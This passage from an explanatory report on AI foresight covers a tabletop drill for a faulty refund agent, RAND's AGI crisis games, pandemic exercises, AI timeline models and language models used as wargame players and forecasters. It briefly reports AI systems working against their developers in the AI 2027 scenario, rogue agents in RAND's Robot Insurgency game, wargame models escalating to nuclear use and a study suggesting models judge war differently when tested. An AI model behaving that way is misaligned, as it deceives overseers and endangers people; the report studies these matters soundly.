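| 09:40 | Refunds are a fifth above normal, but customers have not returned more goods | Whether finance and customer service compare notes |
| 10:30 | The operations director is on a flight until 15:00 | Who decides instead |
| 11:30 | A customer posts a refund notice that shows a stranger's name and address | Whether anyone sees that this is now a data problem too |
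| 14:00 | The supplier confirms that 30 customers' details went to strangers | Whether the team knows its legal deadline |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A journalist asks how many customers the company has underpaid | Whether the company can count them |

**Measures should be set before the exercise**, because people who choose a target afterward tend to find that they met it. The retailer measures three times. Time to detect runs from the first clue to the decision that the agent is at fault, with a target of 60 minutes. Time to contain runs from that decision to the moment the agent can no longer pay refunds. Its target of 30 minutes is ambitious, since only 21 percent of European respondents to ISACA's poll (2026) said they could halt an AI system within half an hour, and 59 percent didn't know. Time to notify runs from the confirmation at 14:00 to the report to the regulator, with a target of 48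 hours because the legal limit is 72.

As of December 2026, the UK's data-protection law, the UK GDPR, requires a company to report a personal-data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Breaches that are unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk are exempt, but that exemption is hard to claim when strangers have thirty home addresses. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, though a company can send an incomplete report and add to it later. If the risk to the customers is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. When the breach happens at a supplier, the supplier must tell the retailer, which is responsible for reporting it to the regulator.

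Wrong payments have no such reporting deadline. When a customer cancels an online order, the seller must refund them without undue delay and within 14 days, usually counted from the day the goods come back. The company can therefore pause the agent on Monday morning and have people work through the queue without immediately breaking the law. It has less time left to repay customers whom the agent underpaid last week. Britain has no general law that requires a company to report a failure just because AI caused it. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but a refund agent normally isn't one. A bank or an online marketplace would have further rules to check.

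The facilitator reads out the injects and otherwise says little. An observer records who decided what, and when. The exercise runs in real time until 13:00 and then skips ahead. When the team decides to stop the agent, everyone waits while the duty engineer removes a test copy's permission to pay refunds, which turns this part of the discussion into a small live exercise.

The team decides at 10:10 that the agent is at fault. The team then spends two hours trying to reach the operations director and arguing with the supplier, which wants the director's written request. At 12:15 the finance director, who has no authority over the agent, tells the engineer to go ahead. The engineer takes 40 minutes to find the right control. After the exercise jumps to Monday afternoon, the data-protection lead at first assumes that the supplier will report the breach, then sends the report on Tuesday at 16:00.

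| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Contain | 30 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Notify the regulator | 48 hours | 26 hours |

**Writing the after-action report.** The report should record what the observer saw separately from anyone's explanation of it, and participants should correct it while they still remember the day. It should also identify what mattered most. In this exercise, the retailer needs an automatic alert more than it needs a faster engineer. An alert on Friday at 18:00, followed by a prompt shutdown, would have prevented about 335 of the agent's 455 wrong refunds. Meeting the shutdown target would have prevented only about 11 (five an hour for two and a quarter hours), since the agent had already made 435 by Monday morning. If the agent handled a hundred times as many requests, though, the slow shutdown alone would cause over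 a thousand wrong refunds.

**Assign each fix to one person, with a date.**

| Gap | What the observer saw | Fix | Who | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everyone agreed that the agent was at fault, and nobody there could order it off | The duty manager may suspend refunds without asking, and won't get into trouble for a false alarm | Operations director | 12 March 2027 |
| Information | Finance had the figures on Friday but checks them on Mondays | An automatic alert when refunds outgrow returns | Finance director | 31 March |
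| Skill | The engineer had never used the control | Every duty engineer uses it on a test copy each quarter | Head of engineering | 31 March |
| Information | The data-protection lead thought the supplier would report the breach | One page listing each deadline and who must meet it | Data-protection lead | 12 March |

In May the retailer repeats the exercise with a different shift and a different fault, so that nobody can pass by remembering the answers. The insurer may well ask about testing too, and Hinton points out that a company can truthfully say it has tested its response plan without ever having rehearsed an AI incident.

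The result about authority is strong evidence whether or not the agent ever fails in this way, because the operations director really was the only person who could order it off. The response times are weaker evidence. Another engineer might have needed ten minutes, and people who know they are in a drill are probably more alert than people on a normal Monday. The organiser made up the 87 hours between the update and the first clue, so the exercise doesn't show how long the company would take to notice a fault that no one had pointed out. To measure that, the company would have to feed wrong refunds into a test copy and see whether the alert goes off.

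The exercise doesn't show how likely the fault is, because the organiser caused it. It also isn't practice against a determined attacker. Fraudsters manipulating the agent might have noticed the shutdown and moved to another system, which a faulty update can't do.

### RAND's Day After AGI games

The best-documented exercises about more advanced AI are RAND's Day After AGI games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the group of senior US officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they recommend what the president should do. In a second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the players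 reconsider their first advice. Some groups also discuss what could have been done beforehand. Players need no preparation, so RAND can run the same scenario with many groups.

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own did it and are spreading through networks worldwide. In all four runs, the first argument was about who was responsible. Players who suspected China wanted to mobilise in the Taiwan Strait, but responding to a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and the US could hardly do both. Some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also found that, like the retailer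 with one agent, they didn't know how to switch off particular machines without switching off everything. Nor did they know whether the government could do it at all.

RAND has since run the format many more times and combined the results of 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were called Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. RAND wanted to find which decisions would matter most in a crisis where economic stability, public trust and technical control all broke down, and which capabilities and plans players thought they would need.

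RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acting as the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also worried that state and local officials would face the campaign first, without a clear line of communication to federal agencies, and that the US and its allies had no good way to jointly identify an attacker.

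RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers a different set of 26 games on economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly all of them warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment benefits could cope. This set also uses the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may appear in both sets. Some of the 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* may overlap too, so the totals from the separate reports can't be reliably added together.

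A recurring problem across very different scenarios is that the government can't examine an advanced AI system quickly and independently. The Robot Insurgency players wanted this ability to find out who had attacked them. The report on the societal warfare games recommends giving the government a better view of AI development, and the report on the economic games recommends that officials be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that build them. Other needs came up in only one kind of crisis, which is less surprising. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in ten games about an AI-designed virus gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

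The script produced some of these findings, which limits how much a government should rely on them. Smith and colleagues' scenario withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were bound to want better ways of identifying attackers. According to the societal warfare report, players found that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. That may be true, but the campaign succeeded because the scenario was written that way, and players can't discover in a two-hour game why Americans believe things. China's moves were also scripted, so the games can't show what China would do or how it would react to an American response.

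Who played also matters. The four Robot Insurgency games had 50 places, and current or former US officials filled 17 of them, 11 in a single game. In another game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad mix, which is good for collecting ideas but less good for learning how a real committee would behave. The researchers also invited people partly for their interest in AI policy, and these people may be more willing than most officials to take a rogue AI seriously.

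The main limitation of these games is that they record which abilities players wished they had, and nobody has shown that those abilities would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or giving players a finished plan to criticise, and either would be the right next step. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the new ability, and judges rated their decisions without knowing which groups had it, the comparison would be much better evidence of whether the ability helps than another list of requests.

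### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Governments don't always fix the gaps that an exercise reveals. In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic over three days. The official report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that officials had completed only eight of them by the time COVID-19 arrived.

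Officials did act on one important lesson by drafting emergency legislation in advance, and parts of that draft went into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But they had not finished the work to help social care cope with a surge of patients. The government had set up a board to follow up on the exercise, then moved many of the people involved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. Each fix needed a deadline, a person responsible for it, and somebody senior enough to object when that person was given another job.

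The design of Cygnus also limited what participants could learn from it. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when the disease was already widespread, so nobody had to try to contain it. Eight months earlier, a much smaller exercise called Alice had dealt with MERS, a coronavirus, and raised the issues of quarantine and contact tracing, but the national plan remained a plan for influenza.

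The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, a new influenza virus from China infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. A draft report in October 2019 found that agencies were unsure who was in charge, that the health department lacked clear authority and money to lead the response, and that the country couldn't produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. The White House later pointed to an executive order on better influenza vaccines, signed in September 2019, as one response to the exercise.

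The first American case of COVID-19 came three months after the draft, which was too little time to rebuild the supply of masks, so it would be unfair to blame every shortage on ignored lessons. Deciding who was in charge takes much less time, yet the government moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020, in the middle of the emergency.

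### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a pandemic exercise in New York. Fifteen people from business, government and public health spent a morning discussing a fictional coronavirus that spreads from pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. Within about three months a real coronavirus was spreading, and people online began to claim that the exercise had predicted it. Others claimed that the organisers had planned the pandemic, and the conspiracy film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* spread that claim widely in 2020.

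The Johns Hopkins centre responded on 24 January 2020 that the exercise had not been a prediction, and that the centre was not now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus. It had chosen a coronavirus because two had already caused dangerous outbreaks, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012. The centre and its predecessors had also run exercises about smallpox and an engineered virus. An organisation that rehearses several kinds of outbreak is likely to rehearse one that resembles a later real outbreak.

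Event 201 did poorly as a prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter of the deaths in the exercise, which covered a shorter period. The exercise's virus came from pigs in Brazil, unlike the real one. The claim that the exercise was a plan for the pandemic fits the facts poorly too. One of its main recommendations was to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic, but within months most governments had closed their borders to many travellers.

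## Judging the output of simulations and language models

Anyone who reads the organisers' script for a tabletop exercise can tell which findings it guaranteed, but this is harder with a simulation or language model. A simulation can run ten thousand times and produce a date for AGI, and a language model can write a hundred stories about 2035 in an afternoon, yet the results may only repeat the inputs. A model's output is evidence about the future if its important inputs are measurements, or if the same method has already given right answers that its builders didn't know. Otherwise the output only shows what follows from the builders' assumptions, which is useful mainly to people who share them.

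### Eight doublings

Suppose that AI agents now succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person 8 hours. A planner wants to know when they will do as well on a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work. The longer task is 250 times as long. If the length that agents can handle keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(2,000 / 8)

The logarithm is 7.97, so the agents need about eight doublings. Counting from December 2026, they get there in 32 months (August 2029) if the doubling time is four months, and in 56 months (August 2031) if it is seven. The two-year difference comes entirely from the planner's choice of doubling time.

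Measurements limit that choice less than one might hope. METR (2026) found that task lengths had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. With a doubling time of 89 days, the planner would wait only 23 months. Someone has to judge whether the recent pace will last, because the data can't settle it. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it was measuring mostly the same models.

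The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The same relative uncertainty around 8 hours would give a range of 3 hours 20 minutes to 44 hours.

The length of task a model can handle depends on the success rate required. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, managed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's records of research tasks that its own staff gave to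 AI. At 80 percent success, the benchmark figure was 33 times as long as the workplace one, even after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 32 | 56 |
| Agents really start at 3 hours 20 minutes | 9.2 | 37 | 65 |
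| Agents really start at 44 hours | 5.5 | 22 | 39 |
| A 50 percent success rate is enough, with a gap like Opus 4.5's | 4.5 | 18 | 32 |
| The tasks are real workplace ones, with the gap Naam found | 13.0 | 52 | 91 |

A planner could call any date from the middle of 2028 to the middle of 2034 "the trend". The trend can also change speed. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that carried over to task length, the 56 months would shrink to between 19 and 43. But METR measured the speed-up on a different index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found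 most useful, so outsiders can't examine the figure.

Extrapolations can be too high or too low. Naam thinks they badly overstate what AI does in real jobs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes the opposite error. At the start of 2026, the long-run trend implied that by the end of the year the best models would complete tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours with 50 percent success. Within about a month, the writer called their own software forecasts much too conservative.

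### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 with a numerical model meant to support its dates. The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could run as 30 copies for each of the company's programmers, with every copy as good as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast.

The simpler of the model's two versions started from METR's data. Agents could then do 15-minute tasks at 80 percent success. The forecasters chose the task length that would count as a superhuman coder, which was 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic and 10 years for Eli Lifland. They gave about a 40 percent chance to steady doubling and about 40 percent to an accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They shortened the wait further to allow for AI helping with AI research.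 Finally, they ran the model many times with randomly varied inputs and reported the spread of dates. (This is known as Monte Carlo simulation.)

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the code. The main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … ) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

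The total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed, because each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Agents that start at 15 nanoseconds, a time horizon 60 billion times shorter, need 46 doublings, which take just under 45 months, so the superhuman coder arrives only about 15 months later. A reader who tried this in the full model found that the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the runs that used the accelerating curve, the shape of the curve mattered far more than anything METR had measured. The 10 percent figure was chosen without much explanation and was not varied between runs.

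The data couldn't have justified the curve either. titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite task length and the other reached tasks that take a few months.

The second version of the model, which its authors preferred, began with the date when AI would reach top marks on a benchmark of research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, which gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation didn't use that curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025, before the fitted range began. Lifland said the fit had informed their dates, which is a much weaker link than a reader of the write-up would assume.

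Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty and promised corrections. Lifland had by then released a version that let the 10 percent vary. The two did not accept that the critique overturned their conclusion, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also asked which better model people should use. titotal offered none and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The critique shows that the model added little support to its authors' judgement, but not that their judgement was bad.

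In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. The first extends METR's trend to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding, the second estimates how long AI then takes to match the best researchers at choosing experiments, and the third covers how fast it improves itself afterwards. With median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Model* also breaks down this nearly five-year shift.

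| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about task length | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

The second row includes a bug, so the old date depended partly on a programming error. It also includes an assumption the authors hadn't noticed they were making, that better software never gets harder to find. They write that fixing these problems changed their views more than the new evidence of the previous eight months did.

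The replacement is easier to judge because its developers say that only some of its inputs come from data and let anyone change the inputs on a website. Kokotajlo reports that replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling moves full automation of coding five years later, to 2034, and that using the recent doubling time of about four months brings it back to 2030. Lifland put his own median a year and a half after the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had also forecast a later date than the old model in April 2025, choosing 2030 when the model gave December 2028.

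### Why median inputs can give the wrong median

Running a simulation once with every input set to its median can give a date far from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. For example, suppose a project has two stages, one after the other, and each is independently equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the single run gives 4 years. The nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median for the whole project is 7 years.

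| | Second stage takes 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage takes 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **2 years** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **6 years** | 7 | 8 | 12 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median is 7. One slow stage makes the whole project slow, and the chance of at least one is five in nine. The single run can also overestimate the median. If the two stages were rival routes to the same goal and only the faster one counted, the single run would give 2 years, but the median of the nine outcomes would be 1.

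According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers in early 2026 compared the project's old most likely year with the result of a single run of its new model on median inputs, and mistakenly reported the difference as a change of mind. The project's own forecasts also differ from the model's output, because its members adjust that output.

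### Fifty years of energy on a hand calculator

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Austria, spent more than seven years and about $6.5 million studying how the world could meet its energy needs up to 2030, but its large model turned out to contain very little. Its final report in 1981 presented a High and a Low scenario from three linked computer models. The first projected energy demand, the second found the cheapest way to supply it, and the third worked out the economic effects. The results were supposed to pass between the models until they agreed. One widely publicised conclusion implied building a nuclear power station every few days for 50 years.

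Bill Keepin, who came to IIASA in 1981 to work on these models, describes in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) how he tried to reproduce their results with a hand calculator. For oil in a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, he used only the models' assumptions about the cost of each type of oil and the maximum rate at which producers could extract it. He used the cheapest oil first, as fast as the limits allowed, and his line ran almost exactly through the published results. He got nearly perfect matches for gas and coal as well, and in almost all cases for the Low scenario too. The models' results were essentially the limits that the analysts had entered.

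Keepin also found that the results were fragile. The program always picked the cheapest option, however small the difference, and fast breeder reactors, a type of nuclear reactor, supplied a large share of the energy because someone had assumed that they would become 2 percent cheaper than the alternative after 25 years. Nobody in 1981 could know the price of a reactor in 2005 to within 2 percent. Keepin repeated the case in an academic journal in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), and he and Brian Wynne published it in *Nature* the same year.

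IIASA's energy researchers objected that Keepin had attacked only the quantitative part of a broad study. He had said so himself, and he praised the programme's work on data. He also took the demand projections as given, so he showed that the supply figures restated their inputs and left the demand figures untested. His main finding, though, was easy to check, and he suggested that few people had done so because the project's size lent authority to its conclusions. With eight doublings everyone can see which number matters, but IIASA's models needed thousands of numbers. Readers of a large model can use his method by trying to derive its headline result by hand from the list of inputs. If they succeed, they can debate the inputs directly, without the model.

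### Scenarios written by a language model

Planners can now get scenarios without building a model. OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two officials had a chatbot write scenarios for their upcoming strategy meetings. They spent about half their time mapping their own organisation, the people it dealt with and the outside forces that could affect it. Then, over seven prompts, the chatbot read the map and listed the organisation's objectives, changes among its partners that could disrupt those objectives, and the "most surprising and impactful" changes in the wider world. It combined these into four contrasting stories, wrote two questions about each and put everything in a table.

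The officials recommend the method to experienced planners for informal discussions, and say the results would need thorough review before official use. They warn that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you." They don't compare the stories with any that people wrote, so their account is evidence that the method is fast, but not that it produces good stories. The officials also set much of the content in their prompts. For example, the organisation faces disruption in all four futures because they asked for that.

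*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared machine-written stories with human ones. Earlier research had collected stories by a varied group of people about how generative AI might affect news and media, and had sorted the effects into 50 types under ten themes. Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each theme. Its stories covered every type of effect that people had thought of for only one theme. Nine of its ten stories on well-being were about mental harm, and none were about physical harm. Newer models may cover more, but the test is still a good one. Planners can write their own list of effects first, then check which ones a model leaves out.

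The researchers then gave GPT-4 the 50 types one by one and had it write each story twice, the second time as if an EU transparency rule for AI were in force. The 234 readers judged that the rule reduced harm to jobs and well-being in the stories but did little for security or social cohesion. Their judgments don't test what the rule would do in reality, because the second version of each story relies on GPT-4's guess about the rule's effects. Barnett and colleagues sensibly call the method a first step before experiments or pilot schemes.

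### Sixty wars in a hundred stories

Suppose an analyst asks a language model for 100 stories about relations between two rival countries up to 2035, and 60 of them contain a war. The 60 percent measures how often this model writes about a war when given this prompt, not the chance that one will happen.

How often a language model's stories include war depends on many things besides the risk of war. Models learn to write stories from existing ones, and people write far more stories about wars than about decades of tense peace between two governments. The word "rival" in the prompt also makes war more likely in the output. A request for contrasting futures would probably produce some wars and some peace whatever the real odds were, much as a set of four exploratory scenarios includes a crisis because its writers wanted one.

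Generating more stories gives a more precise estimate of how often the model writes about war, but it doesn't improve the estimate of how likely war is. If 60 percent of the stories involve war, the standard error of that figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 stories and about half a point with 10,000.

The number of a language model's stories that contain a war could become evidence about the chance of a real war if somebody checked it against real events. An analyst could generate 100 stories about each of several hundred pairs of countries, starting from a date after the model's training data ends, and wait to see which pairs go to war. If 2 percent of the pairs with a war in about 60 of their stories went to war, a count of 60 would correspond to a 2 percent chance of war. If pairs with a war in only 10 stories fought just as often, the count might not help predict war at all.

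The same reasoning applies to a numerical simulation in which 60 of 100 runs reach AGI by 2032. Here, though, the builders chose the range for each input to reflect what they believe, so the 60 percent is their opinion if they also believe the equations.

### Language models as players

RAND's crisis games need a dozen people for two hours. Language models can play every side around the clock for very little money, so researchers have started to use them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early experiment from 2024. In each game, eight copies of one model played eight countries. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. Researchers ran the game with several models and three starting scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes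 as far as using nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

Comparisons with people suggest that this reflects the players more than the nature of crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises a 2024 test in which national security experts and language models faced the same crisis between the US and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and strongly affected by how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to account properly for differences between opponents, a serious fault in a wargame because planners often run wargames to learn how a particular opponent might behave.

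Each company's models also have their own tendencies. In a tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in a game about cooperation and betrayal, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted. *AI Arms and Influence* found striking parallels in its simulated nuclear crises, although it used a later generation of models. An official who ran the same crisis a hundred times with one company's model might therefore mistake that model's tendencies for a general pattern in international politics.

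A wargame's set-up can also change how a model behaves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple, non-technical changes to the 2024 game substantially reduced escalation. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's judgements about war shift when it is being tested. If so, a wargame that looks like a test may not show how the same model would advise a real general.

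Simulated players are still useful for finding moves that planners have missed. If a country blocks a port in one run out of a hundred, the planners can judge for themselves whether a real government would do it, without treating 1% as the actual probability.

### Language models as forecasters

Forecasts are the only kind of language-model output with a proper track record, because people can score them. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports 2024 results from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast.

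Models have improved a lot since then. Alexander's report that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions fits a test from the summer of 2026. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for 104 football matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's forecasts two hours before kick-off scored 0.497, against 0.498 for bookmakers' final odds with their profit margin removed. This Brier score adds the squared errors for all three results, so giving each a third would score 0.667. The 0.001 gap is too small to separate Gemini from the bookmakers over 104 matches. The models could look things up, possibly including the odds, so some of the agreement may come from having seen them.

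A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and compares each model with the base rate, the share of such questions that resolve yes. If one question in ten does, someone who knows only that rate and answers "10 percent" every time will score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. That is lower, and so better, than the superforecasters' 0.096, though they answered a different set of questions. A company that advertises a Brier score of 0.09 for its forecasting system should therefore also report what the base rate would have scored.

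It should also say when the system made its forecasts. The answers to questions about last year may be in a model's training data, so forecasts made before the event, as in the football test, are much better evidence.

This record covers mostly short-range questions. The education ministry from earlier could reasonably ask AI forecasters about junior job adverts in 2028 and update the answer every week at almost no cost. It has much less reason to trust them about the whole software industry in 2031. It also has much less reason to trust them about what would happen if it cut the number of course places, because AI has done worse on conditional questions. Like people, AI forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics in the summer of 2026, so their agreement with human forecasters on that subject is no reassurance. AI may be most useful as an assistant to human forecasters. *From Prediction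 to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which people forecast 23 percent more accurately with a language model's help.

### Checking a number from a machine

A consultancy might tell a ministry that there is a 62 percent chance of an armed conflict over AI between two named countries by 2030. It bases this figure on 500 futures it simulated with a language model, 310 of which contained such a conflict.

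The ministry should first ask for a scored record of past forecasts, because without one it can judge the 62 percent only by the rest of the report. The record has to come from the same method and cover the same kind of question, so good football forecasts don't count. It also has to include the score that forecasting the base rate would have earned. If no record exists, the 62 percent can stay in the report as a description of the simulation, but the ministry shouldn't use it in a calculation like the one about funding course places.

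Next, the consultancy should change each input separately and show what happens to the 62. For a numerical model, that means setting each guessed number to the low and then the high end of its plausible range. If one guess moves the answer from 62 to 15, the ministry should spend its time on that guess. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the companies being forecast to do this testing in public for the models that shape expectations about AI.

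With a language model, the prompt is the input most likely to have determined the result. A quick test is to run the same prompt with two countries that nobody expects to fight. If Portugal and New Zealand go to war over AI in 200 of 500 stories, most of the 62 percent probably comes from the wording. The consultancy can also rewrite the prompt in neutral terms, or have a different person write it from scratch.

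The 500 runs are closer to one opinion repeated 500 times than to 500 pieces of evidence. Using several companies' models helps less than one would expect. In the football test, averaging all seven models improved on the typical single model by only 0.0047, because they mostly agreed already. Models that learned from much the same text will also tend to make the same mistakes. The ministry would gain more from asking a few people who disagree with the consultancy, provided they write down their own estimates before they see the 62.

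Finally, the ministry needs to know which parts of the report a machine wrote. RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting sets a decent example, because its opening pages name the three language models that did the main drafting (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus). This disclosure doesn't make any claim in the review false, but it alerts readers to look for certain slips, such as its two different definitions of the same survey milestone, though people make those too. It also gives an official who asks a chatbot about AGI, and gets an answer much like the review's, a reason not to count the two as separate opinions. A disclosure as short as RAND's is enough for prose, but for numbers and scenarios the consultancy should add the full prompts, the number of runs, and how many it discarded.

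## Publishing a scenario so that it is not read as a prediction

Newspapers can report a scenario as a forecast even when its authors label it accurately, as happened with two of the most widely read AI scenarios. AI 2027 presented its story as its authors' best guess, but they then had to explain that they had never been confident about the year in the title. Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm, wrote "a scenario, not a prediction" at the top of its story about 2028. On the next trading day, shares in many of the companies it named fell at least 4 percent.

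### What AI 2027 described

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published AI 2027 in April 2025. Alexander rewrote the draft to make it more engaging. AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal one of its models. By the spring, OpenBrain has AI that programs better than the best humans, and by the end of the year its AI is close to superintelligence. In the autumn, its researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on to stay ahead of China, and AI kills almost everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can control, and a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

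AI 2027 opened with both "we predict" and "best guess", so readers who took the story as some kind of forecast had reason to, but they misjudged how confident its authors were. In April 2025 the authors thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely single year for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median estimates were later, and the two forecasters disagreed by years.

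| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

According to AXRP, the dates in AI 2027 roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the group started writing. He then pushed his median back a year, but the title stayed the same. When the scenario was published, neither man's median was 2027.

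Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved seven years earlier while he worked on the project. In the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts, he attributes this partly to early results from the timelines model and to better benchmark scores than he had expected. He thinks one of the changes was also partly caused by spending time around people who expected AGI sooner, which is little evidence about AI unless those people knew something he didn't. Authors who spend a year on a scenario may need the same checks as its readers.

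### The delay that newspapers announced

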